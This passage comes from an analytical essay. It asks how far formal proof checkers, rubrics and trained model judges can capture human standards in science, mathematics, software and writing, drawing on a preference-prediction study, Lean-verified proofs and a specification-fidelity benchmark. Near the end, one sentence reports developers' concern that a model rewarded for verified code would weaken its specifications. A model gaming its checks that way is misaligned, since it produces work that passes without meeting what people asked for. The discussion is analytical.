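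If so, collective knowledge blocks both the formal checker and the complete rubric, but it may not block a learned judge. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) distinguishes actions that people can repeat by making the same movement, such as a salute, from actions like a greeting, where the right movement depends on the social setting. Fixed rules suit the first kind. But Collins and Thorne argue that neural networks succeed because they come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that such networks could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. A frozen judge cannot keep up, because it has stopped learning. Collective tacit knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for freezing a contract than for having a machine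 apply it.

Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper", but they recognised it as fringe work and declined to study it. Collins and Thorne list the physicists' reasons, which include never having heard of the author or the journal, the author's thin record, a small circle of authors citing one another, and tacit aspects of style. A program could look up several of these. Collins and Thorne object that it is hard to say how much mutual citation is too much, but a judge trained on examples would learn a threshold.

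Their better objection is that physicists form such opinions largely by talking to one another, whereas a language model has only what people wrote down. This matters most at the frontier of research, where physicists discuss ideas before writing about them. Training a model on physicists' decisions would help, because those decisions reflect the conclusions of their discussions, but it wouldn't help with topics on which nobody has made a decision yet. Also, most of the grounds on the list concern the author and the journal, so a model that learned them could predict the rejection without finding anything wrong with the physics.

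### Three predictors for the same verdicts

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement programs, rubrics and trained models can each capture. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. Nobody made the judgements for the study. Maintainers accepted changes to their software, conferences accepted papers, agencies answered public comments and readers voted for jokes. (Only 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes. The others are totals, such as the number of likes on a post.)

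For each task they compared up to three predictors, which are roughly a formal checker, a rubric and a learned judge. The first, V, uses only the results of programs run on the text. The second, VA, adds criteria in ordinary language, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". A language model marks each criterion as met, partly met, failed or not applicable, and another model learns how to combine the marks. The third, VAT, is a language model with eight billion parameters that they trained directly on the texts and verdicts, with or without the criterion scores, whichever did better.

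They score each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gets 0.5. The two gaps are

$$\text{verifiability gap} = \mathrm{AUC}(VA) - \mathrm{AUC}(V), \qquad \text{articulability gap} = \mathrm{AUC}(VAT) - \mathrm{AUC}(VA).$$

To compare tasks, they also compute the share of the predictable preference that the programs and stated criteria capture together:

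$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(VA) - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}(VAT) - 0.5}$$

In predicting whether a paper will be highly cited, VA reaches 0.724 and the full model 0.888, so the articulability gap is 0.164. The articulated share is (0.724 − 0.5)/(0.888 − 0.5), or 58%.

A gap like this could just mean that the search for criteria stopped too early. The search ran in rounds, in which language models looked at texts that the current rubric had ranked wrongly and proposed new criteria. To estimate what the search had missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't yet seen. If most of the latest catch belongs to known species, few common ones remain. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new, and $G$ the total amount by which the search had raised the AUC. The criteria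 already found account for about $1-\mu$ of what the models tend to propose. If the missing ones are worth no more in proportion, they can add at most

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For votes on short stories, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the missing criteria could add up to about 0.009. That would raise the rubric's score to 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792. For press releases that news outlets picked up, the bound was 0.130, which would raise the rubric's score above the full model's, so a longer search might close that gap entirely. The same is true of three other tasks.

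The bound is less reliable than the main text suggests. Spangher and colleagues tested it at 30 points by cutting a search short and comparing the bound with what the search went on to find. They report in a footnote that it held at all 30, but their appendix records that it held at only 18, with two borderline cases. Most of the failures came early in a search, and from the third round onwards the bound held at 13 of 16 points. The method also can't detect a valuable criterion that language models hardly ever propose. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might write a better one.

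### What the rubrics missed

Gaps appeared in every field, but the figures are based only on the 28 tasks that had a full model. The table shows one task from each field.

| Task | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asker accepts a programming answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Readers vote up a mathematics answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
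| An agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| A BBC article becomes one of the most read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Readers vote up a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| A paper is highly cited | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Readers vote up a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

In their summary, Spangher and colleagues put the articulated share at 85% or more in software, mathematics, law and journalism, but some individual tasks fall below that. The lowest figure for software, 72% for accepted changes on GitHub, depends on a full model that they describe as provisional in their appendix. The gaps are largest for fiction and academic papers. For acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the articulated share is 61%.

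The paper is inconsistent about humour. Its introduction groups humour with fiction and peer review as fields where people can articulate only 61% to 85% of the preference, then calls humour highly articulable. The detailed results support the second description, since the median share for humour is 85%, although programs capture only about 30%. The abstract agrees with these results, naming only peer review and creative writing as having the largest gaps.

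Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but they call the association modest and say that most of the variation remains unexplained. Part of the association may be arithmetic, because a total of many votes depends less on any one voter's whims and is therefore more predictable. The gap in AUC also tends to be larger on tasks where the full model scores higher, which fits this explanation.

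The gaps affect which texts a machine would choose. When a rubric and a full model picked different papers as most likely to be highly cited, the full model's pick was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric's. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 for conference acceptance and 1.5 to 1 for stories.

Spangher and colleagues then had language models write new answers and stories, and ranked the same pool with both predictors. The full model's highest-ranked text averaged about the 70th percentile in the rubric's ranking, while the rubric's highest-ranked text averaged only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. In one pool of 22 stories about a necromancer, the rubric's highest-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Selecting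 hard for stated criteria therefore seems to lose some of the unstated preference, while selecting with the full model keeps more of the stated part. This resembles Goodhart's law, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody asked people which of the generated texts they preferred or trained a model against either predictor.

### How much of the gap is unspoken judgement

Most of the "programs" in the study are poor substitutes for formal checkers. Of the 940 features that the paper classes as verifiable, only 17 came from executable checks, all of them tests run on proposed changes to software. Another 918 were surface statistics such as length. The program for plot structure, for example, measures the story's length, its number of paragraphs and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" become more common after the opening. The verifiability gap is therefore little evidence of what a well-designed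 formal checker could do. But in a separate test on competition mathematics, checking the final answer against a key did not improve predictions of which solutions resembled the official one.

The verdicts don't always reflect quality, either. Citations measure attention, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, and a maintainer may turn down good code because the project has other priorities. For stories on Reddit, when and where in the thread someone posted a story predicted its votes better (AUC 0.829) than the full model did from the text (0.792). Among stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap between the full model and the rubric shrank by about 30%.

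A trained model can exploit features that have nothing to do with merit, so in a stricter test Spangher and colleagues removed everything in the full model's score that a linear combination of suspected confounds could predict. The full model then outperformed the rubric on only three of 13 tasks. They reasonably consider the test too harsh, because it removes any advantage that goes with length, and a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. Still, the full model's advantage remained clear only for votes on stories and citations of papers, both of which measure popularity. It did not remain for conference acceptance, which comes closer to a considered judgement of quality.

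Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the gaps are tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, but one of their tests makes "tacit" harder to apply. They had a language model describe each story in 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria, then trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all the training data, this model kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the rubric. In a smaller trial, removing evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. Words could therefore convey most of what the rubric missed about each story, but nobody had managed to write down the general standard that connects such descriptions with readers' votes.

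### What cannot be said may still be learned

A model trained as a judge learns its standard from examples, so the fact that a standard is tacit doesn't by itself stop a machine from checking essays. The best evidence for this is language. The rules of a language are a standard example of collective tacit knowledge, and no linguist has a complete list of them for English. Yet language models write grammatical English and can recognize ungrammatical sentences. Spangher and colleagues make much the same point about models' ability to understand natural language. The gaps they report are weaker evidence because of the doubts about confounds, but they at least show that a model can predict verdicts better than the best rubric found by a long automated search.

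The learned judge still predicted conference acceptance less well than human reviewers did. The full model reached 0.777, while the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers reached 0.881. This comparison favours the reviewers, because the people who made the decisions had read those recommendations. People's inability to put their judgement into words also still counts against the claim that a contract explains the verdicts, because a model can match that judgement without putting it into words either.

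A frozen judge must also keep working as the people it learned from change. Spangher and colleagues tested this on five tasks. They retrained the full model on earlier years only, then compared its predictions on texts from later years with those of the model trained on all years.

| Task | Trained up to | Tested on | All-years model | Early-years model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets pick up a press release | 2021 | 2022–23 | 0.734 | 0.668 |
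| Readers vote up a joke | 2018 | 2019–20 | 0.783 | 0.741 |
| ICLR accepts a paper | 2024 | 2025 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| A BBC article becomes one of the most read | 2022 | 2023–24 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| A conference selects a paper for a spotlight or talk | 2024 | 2025 | 0.595 | 0.587 |

The models for press releases and jokes became outdated within two years. The press release model did worse than the rubric, and the joke model lost nearly all its advantage over it. The other three models declined so little that the change could be due to chance. The press release model may also have declined partly because it had fewer training examples.

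The rubrics stayed accurate for longer. Refitting their weights on early years alone changed their accuracy by less than the size of the gap, although this too overstates how well they lasted, because the search for criteria had drawn on all the years. On press releases and jokes, the unstated part of the standard went out of date faster than the stated part, which is roughly what Collins would expect of knowledge that depends on taking part in a society. The ICLR result is more encouraging for frozen judges, but it covers only one year, and the renegotiation argument is about what happens "in time".

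### A contract nobody can read

A frozen learned judge counts as a contract in the renegotiation argument, but it lacks several things that people usually want from a contract. Human referees lack some of them too.

People can't put this shared judgement into words, and trying hard doesn't seem to help much. Spangher and colleagues had two people study texts that the full model ranked well and the rubric didn't. The annotators noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, but often found it difficult to say more about them. Language models also read such texts, and another analysis searched the full model's internal features for patterns that someone could name. None of these efforts closed more than 0.025 of the gap between the rubric and the full model on any task.

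An author could still learn something by submitting drafts and seeing how the score changes. She may learn more this way than from the word "significance" on a referee's form, but she can also find changes that raise the score without improving the paper.

If Polanyi is right, nobody can fully put a referee's standards into words, including the referee. Research that Spangher and colleagues cite found that reviewers made overall judgements first and then used explicit criteria to justify them. A journal that keeps its referees can't consistently reject a learned judge because its standards can't be put into words.

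Investigators can contest a referee's verdict by answering the reason he gives for it. Suppose a referee rejects a trial with twenty patients because it has no control group. The investigators can reply that every earlier patient died within a year. Even if the missing control group wasn't what first put the referee off, he gave it as his reason, so if the reply is good he must find another reason or give way. A model trained to judge papers returns only a score, such as 0.31. A language model could write a justification for that score, but refuting that justification would not change the score.

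If the model's score is itself the standard, as the draw is in a lottery, then 0.31 cannot be a mistake and the investigators have nothing to appeal to. If it can be a mistake, the standard is something else, perhaps the referees' verdicts or whatever makes those verdicts right, and the model is a gauge that may be faulty, like the eight-bit adding circuit. Commercial contracts also rely on judgement that isn't written down, as when two parties agree that a named surveyor will set the price of a building. Nobody has written down how the surveyor judges, but the parties can read the clause that names her, and a court can set aside her figure if she took a bribe. A journal could likewise adopt the rule "accept papers that this model scores above 0.6". Even though the editors couldn't read the model, they could read, contest and repeal that rule.

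Contesting verdicts can also improve the judges, though a frozen judge can't learn from objections. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Adding rules didn't reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did.

A learned judge can be amended, but less easily than a written standard. When COPE decided to treat undisclosed use of AI as a ground for retraction, it could add that to its list and leave the other grounds alone. Some developers revise their rubrics during training in a similar way. Teaching a learned judge the same thing would mean retraining it on new examples, which might also change its verdicts on papers unrelated to AI. The editors could check for such changes by rerunning it on old papers, but they would have no written clause to compare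 with the previous version. They could instead leave the model alone and put a written rule in front of it, which works as long as someone can state the change in words.

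## Proofs and programs: what remains when checking is automatic

Mathematics and programming suit such a contract best. A proof kernel applies rules that anyone can read, and it gives everyone the same answer. Any work it still leaves to human judgement is therefore likely to be even harder to give to a machine in science and literature.

### Why mathematicians believe theorems

In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that this hope rested on a mistaken picture of mathematics. Mathematicians almost never write out a full chain of formal deductions. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft if they find it plausible, and then submits it to referees. Readers who believe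 the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. The community treats the theorem as established only after enough of this has happened.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a dispute between two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had announced contradictory results about the same object. Both proofs involved long calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, although each had a strong motive to. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own.

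De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would never go through the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof. Verifying even a small program takes dozens of pages, and nobody sketches such a proof on a napkin or borrows an idea from it. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED", which he would have to take on faith. They didn't expect him to see that word, since any large program contains mistakes. An earlier version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* describes a fast text-searching algorithm that one of its inventors installed in an editor at Berkeley and proved correct. A systems programmer who didn't understand the algorithm later replaced it with a slower one.

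They also raised two logical objections, which would apply even if verifications were short and pleasant to read. First, people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to make an informal step from one to the other. Second, a proof that a program meets its specification is valuable only if people arrived at the program and the specification independently, but in practice, when a program fails, programmers change one to suit the other.

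### What a proof cannot reach

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) makes a related objection by distinguishing algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regards as causal models of those structures. Deduction can verify an algorithm, but it can't guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. More generally, a proof relates formal objects to one another and can't show that any of them matches something outside the formalism.

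In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, verification researchers objected that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee. That is a fair defence of their work, because a proof can rule out many errors even if the chip may still overheat. But it doesn't answer Fetzer's point about which things a proof relates.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) shows how the problem arises without faulty hardware. A programmer who wants to factor numbers specifies that, given a number $C$, her program must produce $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. She writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, even though the proof is correct. She adds that neither $A$ nor $B$ may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. If she requires two whole numbers greater than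 1, no program can meet the specification for 13, which is prime. Smith concludes that a so-called proof of correctness establishes only "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions.

In Smith's other example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers discounted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have prevented the error, since nobody had thought to account for the moon.

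Engineers distinguish verification from validation. As *claimcheck* summarises the software engineer Barry Boehm's version, verification means checking whether people are building the product right, and validation means checking whether they are building the right product. A proof of correctness is excellent verification, but it does no validation. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader who had spent ten years on statistical software made much the same distinction between bugs in a program and errors in its specification. He agreed with De Millo and colleagues, and couldn't recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful.

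### Seventeen million unread lines

Programmers eventually built verifiers that work on a large scale. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) traces how mathematicians came to rely on them. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were only "99% certain". Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, completed in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a kernel could check.

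The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 went much further. Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq. He did not write a paper, because he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Volunteers rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and several independently written checkers accepted it. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof.

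This refutes the prediction that people could only take such a proof on blind faith. Nobody had read the argument, but anyone with a computer could repeat the check. De Millo and colleagues assumed that people would have to learn to trust each verification separately. A kernel is one small program that checks every proof, so confidence in it can grow over years of use, as it does for a much-used theorem.

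Refereeing can fail. A Japanese journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture in 2021, although two prominent mathematicians had reported a gap in it three years earlier. Woit (2026) reports in *Various and Sundry* that a group called LANA has located the gap precisely, at a point where Mochizuki says that two different things are the same. Neither he nor anyone else has given LANA an argument for this.

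Fukui's case shows that formalising a proof can locate an error that a referee only suspected. Fukui is a psychiatrist who thought he had proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined the paper without looking for an error, saying that such proofs almost always contain one, and suggested writing the argument in Lean. When Fukui did so, he had to state every assumption separately, and he found one that he had never proved. He had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but he needed to show that it never took a square value. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, $t^2 + 1$ is not the square of any polynomial, but at $t = 0$ it equals 1, which is a square number.

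The process that De Millo and colleagues described still took place in the Riemann case, around the statement. Alpöge proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had written years earlier. The hypothesis describes where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, and the library's definitions happened to produce a number that nobody had chosen. An early formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude the point 1, so if that number had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Fukui reports that the mathematicians Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed this danger. Two others showed that the number is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point explicitly. After the proof appeared, Andrew Sutherland connected the result to inequalities in arithmetic that don't mention zeros,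 which gave people another way to see that the statement means what it should.

An agreed statement of this kind is close to an ideal frozen contract. Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians still mean the same thing by it. Some mathematical ideas take longer to settle. De Millo and colleagues cite Imre Lakatos's historical work on Euler's formula about the corners, edges and faces of solids, which mathematicians reformulated for almost two hundred years. But changing the definition of a solid creates a new statement and leaves proofs of the old one valid. The renegotiation argument depends on cases in which a community rightly rejects the contract's old verdicts. A checked proof of an agreed statement isn't such a case, because the statement remains proved even if mathematicians lose interest in it.

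Mathematicians also want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct, because they can't use its methods on another problem unless they understand why the argument works. Within five days someone had released a version with about 113,000 lines, and other mathematicians proposed a joint project to write a proof that people can read. Fukui calls what is still missing an "understanding debt".

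### Two statements of Kepler's conjecture

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that people conflate when they say a proof has passed verification: whether the proof is valid, whether the formal statement matches the informal question (fidelity), and whether the result matters. A kernel can determine validity. They hold that machines cannot, even in principle, answer the other two questions.

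Fidelity can turn on the order of a few words, and Kallel and El Louadi take an example from Flyspeck, which was a careful project. Let $\delta(V, r)$ be the share of a ball of radius $r$ that the spheres of a packing $V$ fill. Kepler's limit is $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 74%. A packing can exceed the limit slightly in a finite ball because of what happens near the edge, so the formal statement allows an error that shrinks as the ball grows. One way to write this is

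$$\forall V\ \exists c\ \forall r \geq 1:\quad \delta(V, r) \leq \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r}.$$

In words, for every packing there is a constant $c$ such that the bound holds at every radius. The other way is

$$\exists c\ \forall V\ \forall r \geq 1:\quad \delta(V, r) \leq \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r},$$

which says that a single constant works for all packings. Kallel and El Louadi report an observation by Scharf in 2017 that Hales had established the version in which $c$ depends on the packing, whereas the intended statement needs a single constant.

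Suppose one packing has $c = 10$ and another has $c = 1{,}000{,}000$. In a ball of radius 1,000, the permitted errors are 0.01 and 1,000. The bound for the first packing is about 75%, but the bound for the second is useless, since no packing can fill more than 100% of a ball. If each packing has its own constant, there may be no radius at which the bound is useful for every packing. A kernel will accept a correct proof of either version, but it cannot check which version was intended.

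To judge whether this was a mistake, a reader has to know which question mathematicians were asking. Kepler's conjecture is usually about the density that a packing approaches as the ball grows indefinitely. For any one packing, $c/r$ shrinks to zero however large $c$ is, so the weaker version is enough. Someone asking how big a container must be before every packing comes within 1% of the limit would need the stronger version.

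Deciding whether work is important takes yet another kind of judgement. Fukui points out that nobody had to ask a referee whether the Riemann hypothesis mattered. But few journal submissions are about problems that famous.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete proof in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes. Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs therefore has to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the material.

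That part is harder to read than its size suggests, because the statements rely on 218 definitions written for the occasion. For instance, the file on the closest vector problem, which matters in cryptography, contains forty definitions for four theorems, including its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare every such definition with the standard one. Definitions in Mathlib have already had many readers, but these had not. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that a model did the comparing. (Kallel and El Louadi note that this doesn't prove no person ever read the statements.)

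One of the ten results disproves a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. Every group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same one. For example, the turns of a four-position dial form a group with four elements, and so do the ways of flipping two light switches. These groups have the same algebra, but a quarter turn of the dial takes four repetitions to return to the start, while repeating any combination of flips once undoes it. Connes conjectured that two different groups could not share an algebra if one of them was countable and met two conditions. The ICC condition says that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The other condition, property (T), is a kind of rigidity. OpenAI's model constructed different groups that meet both conditions and have the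 same algebra. In the basic pair, as with the dial and the switches, only one group has elements that take four repetitions to return to the start (Zhou, 2026, *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*).

J. L. Nielsen published a critique within a day. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), a Chinese press report, Nielsen traced 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code and claimed that one of the groups met neither condition. He also wrote his objections in Lean and reported that they compiled without errors, so both sides now had code that Lean accepted. Unless Lean is inconsistent, it can't prove both that a counterexample exists and that the same counterexample fails. At least one side's formal statements therefore didn't mean what their author said they meant, and running the kernel again could not show which side's.

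Kallel and El Louadi classify this as the kind of dispute that takes the most work to resolve, because they think nobody could settle it by reading the statement alone. That seems wrong for a theorem of this form. OpenAI's formal theorem is that groups with certain properties exist, and Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the ICC condition is one of those properties, with its standard definition. The kernel has therefore checked that the groups meet the condition, however the model constructed them and however well the accompanying text describes them. The objection could hold only if another definition is faulty or the kernel has a bug.

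They do mention one definition in the file worth checking, which tests property (T) only on mathematical spaces up to a certain size. An expert had to think about whether this limit matters. It seems harmless for the groups in question, since a countable group that fails the test on some large space also fails it on a small one.

There were other reasons to doubt the critique. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. But four weeks after the announcement, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the 223 lines of the Connes statement and publicly explained what they meant. Some people had resorted to asking language models which side was right.

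Other proofs settled the conjecture. Zhou found a different pair of groups with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had assembled a preliminary manuscript before OpenAI announced its result. His paper gives a proof that mathematicians can read in the ordinary way, and it explains the principle behind both constructions. Weisstein's entry in the reference work MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI. (The critique was still circulating in mid-September, when theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted its abstract, including the sentence "The conjecture remains open.") Much as in the topologists' dispute of the 1970s, an independent proof resolved the disagreement. It showed that Connes's conjecture is false, but not that all 22 definitions in OpenAI's file are right.

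An earlier result from OpenAI had a much easier reception. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and five mathematicians published a readable version of the argument the same day. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that machine checking still requires expert readers and makes the shortage of them worse, because proofs now arrive faster than people can read the statements. Two cases from one company are limited evidence, as they acknowledge, and the Riemann hypothesis had no such trouble because its statement was already in the library.

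Sometimes the formal statement is narrower than the announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove a famous conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

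### Can a machine judge fidelity?

Kallel and El Louadi think that only people can judge fidelity, because of a regress they take from Fetzer. To check that a formal statement $S$ means the same as an informal question $Q$, they say, a machine needs two formal objects, so somebody must first write $Q$ as a formal statement $S'$. But then someone has to check that $S'$ means the same as $Q$, which is the original problem. The regress stops only when a person judges, without further proof, that a formal statement captures an informal question.

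This does show that no derivation can settle fidelity, because a derivation starts from formal statements and can't establish that they were the right ones. But only a formal checker needs two formal objects. A learned judge can read the question in English, as an expert does, and give its opinion without any $S'$. The expert has no derivation either, so if lacking one disqualified the judge, it would disqualify the expert too, much as Kripke's regress would count against addition as well as literary judgement.

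Kallel and El Louadi reply that people decided which statements match in the collections used to score automatic translation into formal languages, so a good score can't certify a match for a question that nobody has yet paired with a formal statement. The standard does come from people, but a medical student also learns to read X-rays from cases that other doctors have labelled, and eventually reads new ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can do the same with formal statements.

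*claimcheck* reports such an experiment. It uses 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal version of it. Some pairs are deliberately mismatched, for example with a changed number or the opposite meaning in the formal version. In others the formal version has a different form but the same meaning, so a judge can't succeed just by noticing edits. The formal versions are in Lean, in the proof assistants Isabelle and Rocq, and in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still pass that verifier.

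The method uses two models. The first translates the formal version into English, and the second compares that translation with the original requirement. The first model doesn't see the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever specification comes next as sorting. When the experimenters did show it the requirement, the share of mismatches the second model caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

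The table gives the average of the percentage of matching pairs that the judge accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it rejected. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked directly | 54.7 | 62.5 | 55.4 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with blind translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
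| Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked directly | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

The models differed widely. DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off, did little better than guessing on Lean and Rocq. Gemini scored above 90 everywhere without any special method, and with a variant of the two-step method it scored barely higher than when the experimenters gave it a list of harmless rewrites. These results count against the claim that only people can apply the meaning of a question to a new formal statement, though they don't show that this meaning is independent of the people who ask the question.

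The test was fairly easy, however, because the statements were short and most of the mismatches in Isabelle and Rocq were plain negations, the easiest kind to spot. The Connes statement, by contrast, relies on 22 definitions of its own. If a judge were right about each definition 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would be right about all 22 only about a third of the time ($0.95^{22} \approx 0.32$). The test also compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show how an expert would have scored.

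People often make these mistakes too. *claimcheck* cites a benchmark whose creators reviewed their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated. An imperfect learned judge could still help by pointing an expert to the definitions most worth reading.

Using such a judge to train other models is riskier. *claimcheck* also cites the system AlphaVerus, whose developers worried that a model rewarded for verified code would learn to weaken the specification. They added a step that tries to write a trivial program satisfying the specification. If it succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. A formal checker can therefore catch some failures of fidelity, but only when the program is recognisably trivial. It would catch the program that factors every number into 1 and itself more easily than a swapped quantifier.

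### Passing the tests and getting merged

De Millo and colleagues thought that specifications for algorithms and for working software differ in kind. An algorithm's specification is short and can stay the same for centuries, while one for working software may be as long as the software itself and change daily or even hourly. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay, including different rates for going uphill and downhill.

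Length is only part of the difficulty. Smith gives the example of specifying a refrigerator for an outside supplier. It must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. A cool plastic bag might meet these requirements, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. People who sign ordinary contracts rely on common sense to exclude such things, but a formal checker has none, so somebody has to think of each one in advance.

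Most programmers rely on tests instead of proofs. A test suite is a contract too, although it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Suppose an AI agent fixes a bug in a shared project by copying a 200-line function and changing one line of the copy, and the change passes every test. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to merge, may well refuse it, because the next person to correct one copy will probably forget the other. She could add an automatic check for duplicated code. But she might refuse the next change because the project doesn't need the feature, which is a judgement about importance and has little to do with whether the code works.

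*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared. So models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still fall well short of this standard. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the shortfall is a matter of judgement, since maintainers also refuse changes that contain ordinary bugs. We also can't conclude that a machine can't apply maintainers' standards, because Spangher and colleagues could partly predict which changes maintainers on GitHub would accept.

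Such predictions may not stay accurate for long. A maintainer who plans to replace part of a program next year has good reason to refuse improvements to that part that she would have welcomed last year. Her earlier decisions were sound when she made them, but she has since changed what the project is for, and a contract trained on those decisions would go on accepting the improvements.

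## Good writing: critics, graders and scoring machines

A software maintainer can run tests before deciding whether to accept a change, but an editor has no such tests for a short story. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether any of an editor's judgment can be reduced to rules. Examiners, who have to grade thousands of essays fairly, have measured how often two readers of the same essay agree.

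### Hume's critics and Kant's poet

Hume observes in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everybody praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, but that critics disagree about particular works because they mean different things by these words. Critics could therefore all accept a rubric that lists "elegance" and still disagree about which works meet it.

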